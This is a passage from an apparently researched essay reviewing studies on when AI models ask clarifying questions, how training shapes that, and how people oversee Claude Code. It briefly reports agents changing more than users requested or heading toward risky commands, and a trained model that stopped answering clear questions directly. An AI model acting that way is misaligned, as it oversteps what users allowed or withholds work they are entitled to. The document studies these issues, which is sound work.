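| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made Qwen ask far more often, but almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones. It changed how readily the model asked without teaching it when to ask. Training did teach it that, at least on requests of this kind. (The next section discusses why ordinary training discourages questions.)

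It's less clear how much the questions improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each final answer from 0 to 1 on how well it matched what the user originally wanted. Training raised Qwen's score from 0.49 to 0.64 when only the goal was unclear. But it also raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the trained model hardly asked anything, so training seems to have improved the model's answers in general. Only the vaguest requests showed a clearly larger gain, from 0.38 to 0.67, and the questions might explain the difference.

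Agents ask more often when they have a tool for asking, though models differ a lot. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through its actions and Claude's halfway through. By then, an agent planning the offsite might already have written to several venues.

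In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of missing information lead agents to ask questions. They made versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input, totaling 20,160 runs. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question.

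| Information given | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

For the last column, Huang, Li and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This generously assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. Even so, the estimate for missing constraints barely rises, which implies that agents asked questions in only about one in twenty of those runs.

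The 4.7% is partly a product of the test, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule nobody has told it about. But the pattern is still worrying, because an agent that doesn't know the spending limit can book the whole offsite without noticing that anything is missing. A missing goal is easier to catch because the agent gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask and lets the person see that something is wrong.

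The harness, which is the software around the model, affected how often agents asked questions. When information was incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The models were the same, so how rarely agents ask depends partly on the harness, although NullClaw accounts for most of the difference.

### Asking about the right things

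A model may detect that information is missing without identifying what it is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using problems in which the missing facts are known exactly. Suppose a model has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of the answer, it needs to be told whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The researchers call the number of facts needed $k$, so $k$ is 3 here.

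On logic problems, models almost never thought they already had enough information. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model chose exactly the right set of facts to ask for more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were, and telling the models how many were missing helped only a little. The models solved the problems when Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave them the missing facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask.

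A bad first question usually did little harm. Models that asked an irrelevant question and then a useful one got all the information they needed nearly as often as models that asked a useful question first. For 12 of the 14 models tested, the difference was within 5 percentage points.

In the study's logic and gene regulation problems, models often learned more from a fixed number of questions when they could spread them over several turns instead of asking them all at once. Presumably the early answers helped them choose the later questions. A chat user would probably prefer to get five questions in one message, though the model may learn less that way. However, in some maths problems, models that could ask only one question per turn tended to stop early and guess.

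The order of questions can matter too. In problems based on medical guidelines, where one finding determines which test to do next, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even if they eventually learned everything they needed.

### Knowing when to stop

Models can also fail by asking too many questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with several possible meanings, one of which a simulated user had in mind. Each model could ask for clarification up to five times. It earned one point for settling on the right meaning and lost points for the amount of text it wrote and for unhelpful behavior, such as asking about something irrelevant or continuing to ask when the meaning was already clear.

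| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

Ta and colleagues conclude that success rates alone can hide poor questioning. That seems right for Llama 4 Scout, which succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 but took almost twice as many turns. K2-Think's low score is harder to interpret because it mostly reflects how much the model wrote. K2-Think took about twice as many turns as Llama 4 Scout, but its length penalty was about 20 times as large. A user might be more annoyed by four questions than by one long one.

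The researchers also compared each model with a planning program that had information on the possible meanings and which questions would distinguish them. The planner did better than answering immediately, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 achieved a little under half of that improvement. In a product-search version, where the user's request matched several products, none of the three models tested did clearly better than answering immediately.

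When the simulated user sometimes contradicted themselves, Llama 4 Maverick found the right meaning almost as often as before (76.9% of the time, down from 77.5%), but its average number of turns rose from 1.6 to 2.5. Qwen 3.5 Flash needed more than twice as many turns and became less accurate.

### Using the reply

In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) argue that the harder problem comes after the user replies. They trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on conversations about financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards, they asked for it on 68% and 71% of ambiguous questions. But when they asked, the Llama model's final answers were right only 28% of the time, and the Qwen model's only 18%.

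The simulated user gave useful information only if the model's question matched the one the researchers had in mind, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". Some of the failures must therefore come from asking the wrong question, as Su and Healey acknowledge, so the results don't show that the models misunderstood the replies.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues isolated the problem better in a game of 20 Questions. They gave several models the same finished list of questions and answers and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models named it more reliably, so some failures come from using the answers poorly.

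### Coding agents with a client to ask

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 software projects adapted from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent got an incomplete request and some files, and could ask any number of questions. A second model played the client, and a third checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and it passed only if the software passed every test.

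The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects. For two cheaper models, the researchers also varied what the agent could find out:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| All requirements given at the start | 75% | 71% |

Questions clearly helped, but the jump from 6% to 49% probably overstates how much they would help in practice. The tests require the software to accept particular inputs and produce particular outputs, and the agent had to learn some of these details from the client. Without questions, it could write a sensible program and still fail because it chose a different file format. Even with no questions, the two agents met more than a third of the individual requirements.

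The agents also stopped asking questions too soon, which accounts for most of the information they missed. By the end of the questioning, the client had fully explained 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents usually understood the requirements that the client fully explained. When tested on those, they gave wrong answers 3% to 6% of the time and incomplete answers 2% to 15% of the time.

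Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could also ask questions during the coding. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new information, which would fit the split-instruction results. It's also possible that agents that could ask later asked less at the start and committed to a design too early. Either way, the result favors a thorough conversation at the beginning. The original Upwork conversations partly support this. On average, 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. But the rest came later, and early questions can't reveal requirements the client hasn't thought of yet.

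These agents had instructions to ask about anything unclear, so the benchmark measures how well they ask more than how willing they are to do it. The same is true of *ClarEval* (2026), which makes vague coding problems out of clear ones. For example, a request for the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string becomes a request for a palindrome that uses the string. *CONTRA* (2026) guards against needless questions by testing agents on 419 vague problems and 80 complete ones, and counting any question about a complete problem as a miss. (How often Claude Code asks its users questions in practice comes up in a later section.)

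### What a question costs the user

All of these benchmarks use simulated users or none. Zhang and colleagues say their results are probably an upper bound because their simulated user is so cooperative. These studies therefore provide the least evidence about $c$, the penalty for asking a question in the calculation above.

Horvitz collected some evidence from a few real users, though it was more about offers of help than questions. He recorded how long people spent reading an email before they opened LookOut's scheduling tools. The time rose with the length of the email and then levelled off, and in the example he gives it stayed within about ten seconds. People seemed to want to finish reading first, so a useful offer could still be annoying if it came too early. LookOut used these timings to decide when to offer help, and if the user ignored its question, it apologized and disappeared.

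A chat user has just pressed send and is waiting for a reply, so a quick question doesn't interrupt anything. But someone who has given an agent a task may have gone off to do something else, and a question halfway through the job can leave the agent idle for hours. This is another reason for agents to ask early, while the person is still there.

The wording of the question probably matters too. People in usability tests struggled to put their intentions into words, so an open question like "What are your goals for the offsite?" may be as much work to answer as the original request was to write. A narrower question like "Is this for the whole team or just the managers?" takes a second to answer.

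### Asking or stating an assumption

A model can also guess, say what it assumed and carry on. The offsite itinerary might begin with "I've assumed twelve people and a budget of $5,000". The manager then has a plan without answering any questions if the guesses are right, and can correct them in the next message if they aren't.

None of the benchmarks above compares stating an assumption with asking, but the earlier calculation can be extended to cover it. Take the vague request, where the guess is right 80% of the time and asking a question means a loss of 0.1. Suppose the manager loses 0.3 by reading and correcting a plan based on a wrong assumption. If the manager always notices the mistake, the expected loss from stating an assumption is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, less than the loss from asking.

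However, if the manager notices only half of the wrong assumptions, the expected loss rises to 0.23 and asking is better. With these numbers, stating assumptions is better than asking only if the manager catches more than about 88% of the wrong ones. So the assumptions need to be few and easy to see, perhaps in a line at the top of the itinerary.

The split-instruction results are another reason for models to ask a question at the start instead of guessing. A wrong assumption stays in the conversation after the user corrects it, and models sometimes keep building on their old answers.

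Stating an assumption also does little good if the agent has already acted on it. A manager who reads "I assumed the deposit was fine" can't get the money back. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An agent planning the offsite could similarly draw up a shortlist of venues for twelve people, state that number at the top, and ask the manager to confirm it before paying a deposit.

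## Training on single replies compared with training on whole conversations

Models rarely ask clarifying questions, possibly because of how companies train them. In a common method, a rater reads a conversation up to some point, compares two or more possible next replies from the model, and picks the best. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the ones the rater picked. These choices are single-turn preferences, because the rater makes them without seeing how the conversation continues.

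Suppose a rater is comparing two replies to the opening message "plan my team's offsite". One reply is a two-day itinerary, and the other asks how many people are coming. The rater isn't the manager and has no team in mind, so the itinerary's guesses can't be wrong for them, and it looks like a lot of useful work. Asking the question would lead to a better itinerary in the assistant's next reply, but the rater never sees that reply.

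Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models guess, though they call the explanation speculation. They also criticize settling disagreements between raters by majority vote. If most raters picture a relaxed weekend in the country, the label favors the itinerary that suits them, which doesn't help a manager who needed a strategy meeting.

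Models seem to have some of the ability they need to handle ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models able to recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge them still typically answered such questions more than 95% of the time. This may be because training rewards guessing, but it could also be because a company decided that its users want fast answers.

### What preference training changes

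In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues looked for the effect in older models. They gave GPT-3.5 the earlier messages from conversations in which a person was teaching, persuading or giving emotional support, and had it write that person's next message. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of these.

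To find out which part of training was responsible, they trained a small model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it on the emotional support conversations at ten points during each stage. The first stage, in which the model learned to imitate example conversations, had no clear effect. During the second, in which it learned from preferences, it did the same thing as the human supporters at the same point in the conversation less and less often, after correcting for chance.

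Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training makes models ask and acknowledge less, but their figures for Mistral are mixed:

| Share of messages | Human supporters | Mistral before preference training | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgments | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Follow-ups fell and acknowledgments rose, while clarifying questions were too rare at both points for their change to mean much. Agreement with the humans fell for all three, so the trained model acknowledged people more often but at less suitable moments.

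The evidence that models' replies contain fewer questions comes mainly from a set of Llama models trained on preferences from real people. After preference training, the three behaviors became 7% or 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method, and agreement with humans fell by about 40%.

Shaikh and colleagues also checked the preference data behind the Mistral experiment. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones, as the explanation predicts. But the preferences are synthetic, so they don't show how human raters react to questions. The replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways.

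### Models that repeat a wrong answer

In maths, a program can check the answer, so developers can do single-turn training without raters. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model trained this way responds when it gets a problem wrong and the user replies "try again". When the model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave exactly the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of cases.

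That figure overstates how often the model repeats itself in general, because a problem is no longer counted once the model solves it, and varied answers are more likely to include the right one. But Liu, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared other models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of distinct answers fell from 78% to 66% in a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38% to 15% in one with 1.5 billion.

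Their explanation is that training concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of giving answer $y$ to problem $x$, then the probability that two independent attempts match is

$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)^2$$

When told to try again, a model that splits its probability evenly between two answers repeats its first answer half the time. If it puts 90% on one of them, it repeats itself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). These figures assume that the user's reply doesn't change the probabilities. The model can read "try again", but single-turn training never rewarded it for acting on those words.

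Liu, Wang and colleagues trained five small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on maths problems with up to five attempts each. After every wrong answer, the model saw "try again". A correct answer received a smaller reward the later it came, and repeated answers reduced the reward. All five models improved on the kind of maths they had trained on. One model's share of problems solved within five attempts rose from 79.7% to 88.5%. The multi-turn training also improved first attempts, so in these models there was no trade-off between answering well the first time and revising well.

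This is a different skill from asking questions, because the problem already contains everything the model needs. It's closer to giving up "3 hours" in the snowball problem. Single-turn training might therefore contribute to the losses in the split-instruction experiment, although nobody in that experiment told the model it was wrong.

### Labels that wait for the final answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to delay the label. In their double-turn preferences, a reply gets its score only after the user has answered any question it contained and the model has replied again. They used short factual questions for which several annotators had found different acceptable answers, and treated each answer as belonging to a different simulated user. The procedure for each request is:

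1. One model writes six possible clarifying questions, and another writes a direct answer.
2. Each simulated user replies to each question according to what they meant.
3. A model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives that user a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users whose final answer was right. A direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies as it stands.
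5. Higher-scoring replies become the preferred ones in training. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

For example, three people ask "When did France last host the World Cup?" One means men's football (1998), another women's football (2019) and the third men's rugby (2023).

| First reply | Users who end up with the right year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "1998." | Men's football | 1/3 |
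| "Do you need the exact dates?" | Men's football | 1/3 |
| "Football or rugby?" | Men's football, rugby | 2/3 |
| "Men's football, women's football or rugby?" | All three | 1 |

The question about exact dates gives the model no useful information, so it still answers 1998 and satisfies one user. The direct answer does equally well, and the question loses the tie. "Football or rugby?" beats the direct answer but loses to the question that separates all three readings. A single-turn rater who was thinking of men's football would probably have chosen "1998", which is correct, short and immediate.

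The tie rule discourages pointless questions, but in effect it sets the penalty for asking close to zero in the earlier calculation of when to ask. If a direct answer satisfied nine users out of ten and a question satisfied all ten, the question would win, and nine users would have to answer a question they didn't need. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes training a model with an adjustable penalty for asking. The trained model earned a higher average reward than prompted models at every penalty setting.

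Zhang, Knox and Choi mainly report F1 scores, which rise when the model's final answers match those the users wanted and fall when the model misses some or adds wrong ones.

| Model's behavior | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
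| Chooses whether to ask, before double-turn training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, after double-turn training | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The model trained on double-turn labels scored 4 to 6 points higher than the one trained on single-turn labels. Both models always ask a question, and their training only compared questions with other questions, so the result shows that judging questions by the final answer helps a model learn which one to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi didn't train a model on single-turn comparisons between a guess and a question, so they didn't test the original suspicion that single-turn labels favor the guess.

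The simulated users may also have been too helpful. They knew the answer they were looking for, which a person asking a factual question doesn't. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply could still include a hint. This might be why asking helped even on requests with only one accepted answer, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 for direct answers to 38.3. (Zhang, Knox and Choi's interpretation is that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general.)

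Models learned less about when to ask a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi report a 3% improvement over existing methods at recognizing requests the model could safely answer immediately. The Llama 2 version was 61.9% accurate on this test, compared with 55.4% for random choices. Its choices matched human judgments of which requests were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained to make the decision reached 59.0%, but using its decisions led to slightly worse answers, perhaps because some of the questions it selected drew replies the answering model couldn't use.

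### CollabLLM's multi-turn reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea to longer tasks, such as writing an article or a program with someone. Their multi-turn reward scores a reply by how well the rest of the conversation turns out on average. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the model's reply, $f$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

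$$MR(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

The score for a whole conversation $t$ has three terms:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(t, g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

$S$ measures the finished work, for example by running the program against tests. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive or engaging the conversation was.

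Nobody can know all the ways a conversation might continue, so Wu and colleagues estimated the average by forward sampling. For each candidate reply, they simulated three continuations of up to two more turns, with GPT-4o-mini as the user. They showed the simulated user the goal, such as the finished article, but instructed it to be vague at first, put in little effort and sometimes make mistakes.

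In an invented example, a coding model can either ask the user a question or guess. When it asks, the program passes its tests in two of three simulated continuations, the conversations average 1,200 tokens, and the judge rates their interactivity at 0.8. Using the formula with the $\lambda$ that Wu and colleagues chose for code, 0.0005, the question scores 0.67 − 0.60 + 0.80 = 0.87. When the model guesses, all three programs fail, the conversations average 1,600 tokens, and the interactivity rating is 0.3, so the guess scores 0 − 0.80 + 0.30 = −0.50. The question gets credit only because the simulation continues after it, since no work is finished when the model asks.

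One of the paper's examples shows the problem with scoring only the next reply. A user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. The untrained model writes one that also puts everything in lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first replies with a question about the user's preferences. A language-model judge that scored only the helpfulness of the next reply rated the function higher. A score based only on finished work was zero for both replies, because one was wrong and the other wasn't an answer yet. The multi-turn reward was clearly higher for the question, especially when it was calculated two or three turns ahead.

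That is a single example, but Wu and colleagues also trained separate models on the document task with different rewards. Looking one, two or three turns ahead when computing the reward worked better than not looking ahead, even when both rewards had the same three terms. Because the terms were the same, this comparison is the cleanest evidence that the later turns themselves matter. Looking further ahead generally helped, but they settled on two turns because each extra turn requires more computation during training.

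### How large the gains were

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and compared the trained version with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions and be proactive. The table shows the version of CollabLLM that scored best on most measures.

| | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document similarity to target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
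| Programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% over the best alternative on the tasks. That's accurate but sounds better than it is, because the scores started so low. The 32% improvement in maths came from solving 16.5% of the problems instead of 12.5%, or eight more out of 200. Most of the programs still failed. CollabLLM's conversations were also 8% to 18% shorter than the prompted model's.

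The largest gains were in interactivity, and they depend entirely on a language-model judge's scores. A judge also marked the maths answers, but it had the correct solutions to compare them with. The document and code scores didn't need a judge.

The large rise in interactivity is unsurprising because the training rewarded it. The judge is instructed to give the top rating only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a higher score partly means more questions. Under the formula, an engaging conversation that produces a broken program can receive as high a reward as a dull one that produces a working program. On documents, the task score improved by 0.018 over the prompted model (on a scale from 0 to 1) and interactivity by 0.30. If the terms count equally, most of the model's gain there came from the judge's opinion of the conversation.

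There are signs that CollabLLM asks too many clarifying questions. After training on code, it was tested on clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also stopped answering many of the clear questions directly, and its accuracy on them fell from 90% to 72%.

The study with people is more reassuring about the questions, though the effects are small. Each of 201 participants wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight exchanges. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased user satisfaction by 17.6%. This appears to be the gap between the 56.9% of its users who rated their document "very good" and the 39.3% who did so with the original model. The averages are much closer. According to Microsoft's blog post on the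 research, *CollabLLM*, the model beat the best alternative by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, on ten-point scales, and saved users 129 seconds.

The study's rules may have favored an assistant that asks questions. Participants made notes beforehand and were told to share them gradually instead of pasting them in all at once. Some still liked the questions themselves, and one said they raised things "you never thought of". Another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

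### When the practice user isn't realistic

Multi-turn training needs thousands of conversations, so the user is almost always simulated, and the model may learn habits that work only with the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another trained with a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

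Next, 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. The role-play training had looked successful when the assistant was tested with the simulator it had trained with, where its scores rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

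Suh and colleagues also trained another copy of the assistant to write only the next reply in real conversations, with the same judges scoring that reply alone. On a benchmark of real requests, this single-turn assistant beat all three assistants that had practiced whole conversations with role-playing simulators, winning 57% to 63% of the time. It tied with the assistant that had practiced with the fine-tuned simulator.

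The benchmark favors single-turn training because it tests one reply to a fixed conversation and can't reward a question that helps later in the conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better than the single-turn one, but only by 1 to 2 points out of 100. The study with people didn't include the single-turn assistant. So, at least for small models, scoring whole conversations isn't enough to make an assistant better overall, and training on real conversations scored one reply at a time can work better than training on whole conversations with an unrealistic simulated user.

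It's also hard to tell which simulators are realistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave too much information at the start, so an agent that practices with them has little need to learn to ask for it.

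Zhou and colleagues rated user simulators on a 100-point scale of similarity to human users. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which played the users in CollabLLM, scored 72.1. A simulator fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, much like the one that worked well for Suh and colleagues, scored only 62.0. Training on messages from people writing essays with a chatbot may not help much when a simulator has to imitate someone who wants to change a flight.

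A simulated user can also be too predictable. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user earned higher rewards during training but became worse at the actual tasks. An agent trained with a more varied simulated user did better on them.

### Users who don't know what they want

CollabLLM's simulated users already know what they want, and the model can find out by asking. But the manager may not know what kind of offsite would suit the team, so asking "What atmosphere do you want?" would not help. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates users in this situation. They start with broad wishes, such as a poem with an animal in it, and discover narrower ones when the model shows or suggests something close. The model earns a point for each new wish the user discovers and loses up to a point for writing too much.

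The trained models learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one of them. In creative writing, the best trained version of Llama helped simulated users discover 42.4% of the wishes that counted towards the score, compared with 38.2% for the original Llama and 37.3% for CollabLLM. Kim and colleagues think CollabLLM did poorly because it asked questions that users couldn't answer yet, but they designed the simulator around users who can't answer such questions.

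Their results are another reason to be careful about rewarding engagement. A language-model judge gave one of their Llama versions 92 out of 100 for interactivity, but users discovered slightly less with it than with a version that scored 33. The higher-scoring version kept offering options, but sometimes the user needed it to pick one and proceed with the draft.

In a study of 75 people, 84% of those using DiscoverLLM rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with a prompt. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

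Other researchers are working on the simulated users. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes training a simulator and then using its private reactions to coach the agent on individual replies. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes an experiment that degrades the simulated user's messages before they reach the agent, to see whether practice with a less informative user helps.

It isn't clear how much of this has reached the products people use. Microsoft says it is "exploring" CollabLLM, and its account of the method covers simulations and the writing study, with no mention of Copilot or any other product.

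## Approvals, interruptions and questions in Claude Code

Products provide better evidence of how people supervise agents than simulated users do, because simulated users never get bored or click a button without reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 in Claude Code and other agents that run on the company's models.

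One message can set off a lot of work. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to log their work with coding agents publicly. Those sessions contain about nine tool calls for every message from a person. During a turn like this, person and agent can make contact in three ways:

- **Approval:** Claude Code shows a command or a file change and waits for the person to allow or refuse it.
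- **Interruption:** The person stops Claude while it is working.
- **Question:** Claude stops and asks the person something.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who approves actions is a gate, and a person who can interrupt them is a switch. Claude has to notice that it needs help before it can ask a question. At the time of the study, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

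### How long a turn lasts

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

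A person can easily watch all of a typical turn, but few people will watch one that lasts 45 minutes. Anthropic notes that the increase didn't jump when new models came out, so better models probably aren't the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent or given it bigger jobs. Turn length is only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

### Who stops the work, and why

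Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

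Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical details or correct Claude | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
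| To clear up a vague or partial request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were because a request left something out, which is the problem most clarification benchmarks test. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied context or a correction. A user who stops Claude because it is hanging, or because they already have what they need, hasn't necessarily caught a mistake.

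Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Anthropic found instead that Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted it. The programmers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, and the two studies may also count questions differently.

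Both kinds of stop were rare compared with complaints after a turn ended. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. The median turn in these sessions lasted about 20 seconds, so waiting for Claude to finish was often easier than stopping it.

### Are experienced users watching more closely?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee Claude, but do it by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. These users interrupt Claude more often than less experienced users do, which we wouldn't expect if they had stopped paying attention.

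That's a reasonable argument, but other explanations would produce the same curves, including two that Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

Switching from approvals to interruptions could also raise the interruption rate by itself, because a user who dislikes a command can refuse it at an approval prompt but has to interrupt when auto-approval is on. Suppose a turn has three prompts and a user independently approves each with a probability of 93%. The user will refuse at least one in about 20% of turns (1 − 0.93³), or in about 9% if the probability is 97%. An increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns might not make up for the lost refusals. The number of prompts is invented, and real refusals probably cluster, but the example shows how people could interrupt more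 while stopping the agent less often overall.

The curves may also reflect which users stay. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent frustrating may have left long before reaching that many, so the averages could rise with experience even if no individual changed their habits.

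Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company treats this decline as good news and the rise among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings could be right, since the models were improving and the employee figure is per session while the customer figure is per turn. But that means we can't judge the quality of oversight by the number of interventions.

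One survey gives some support to the idea that people keep watching. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. However, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, and the survey compared developers by how much autonomy they gave agents, not by experience.

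The reasons these developers gave for intervening may explain how both findings can be true. Among them, 65% stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may watch for work that goes off course much more than they check whether each action is safe.

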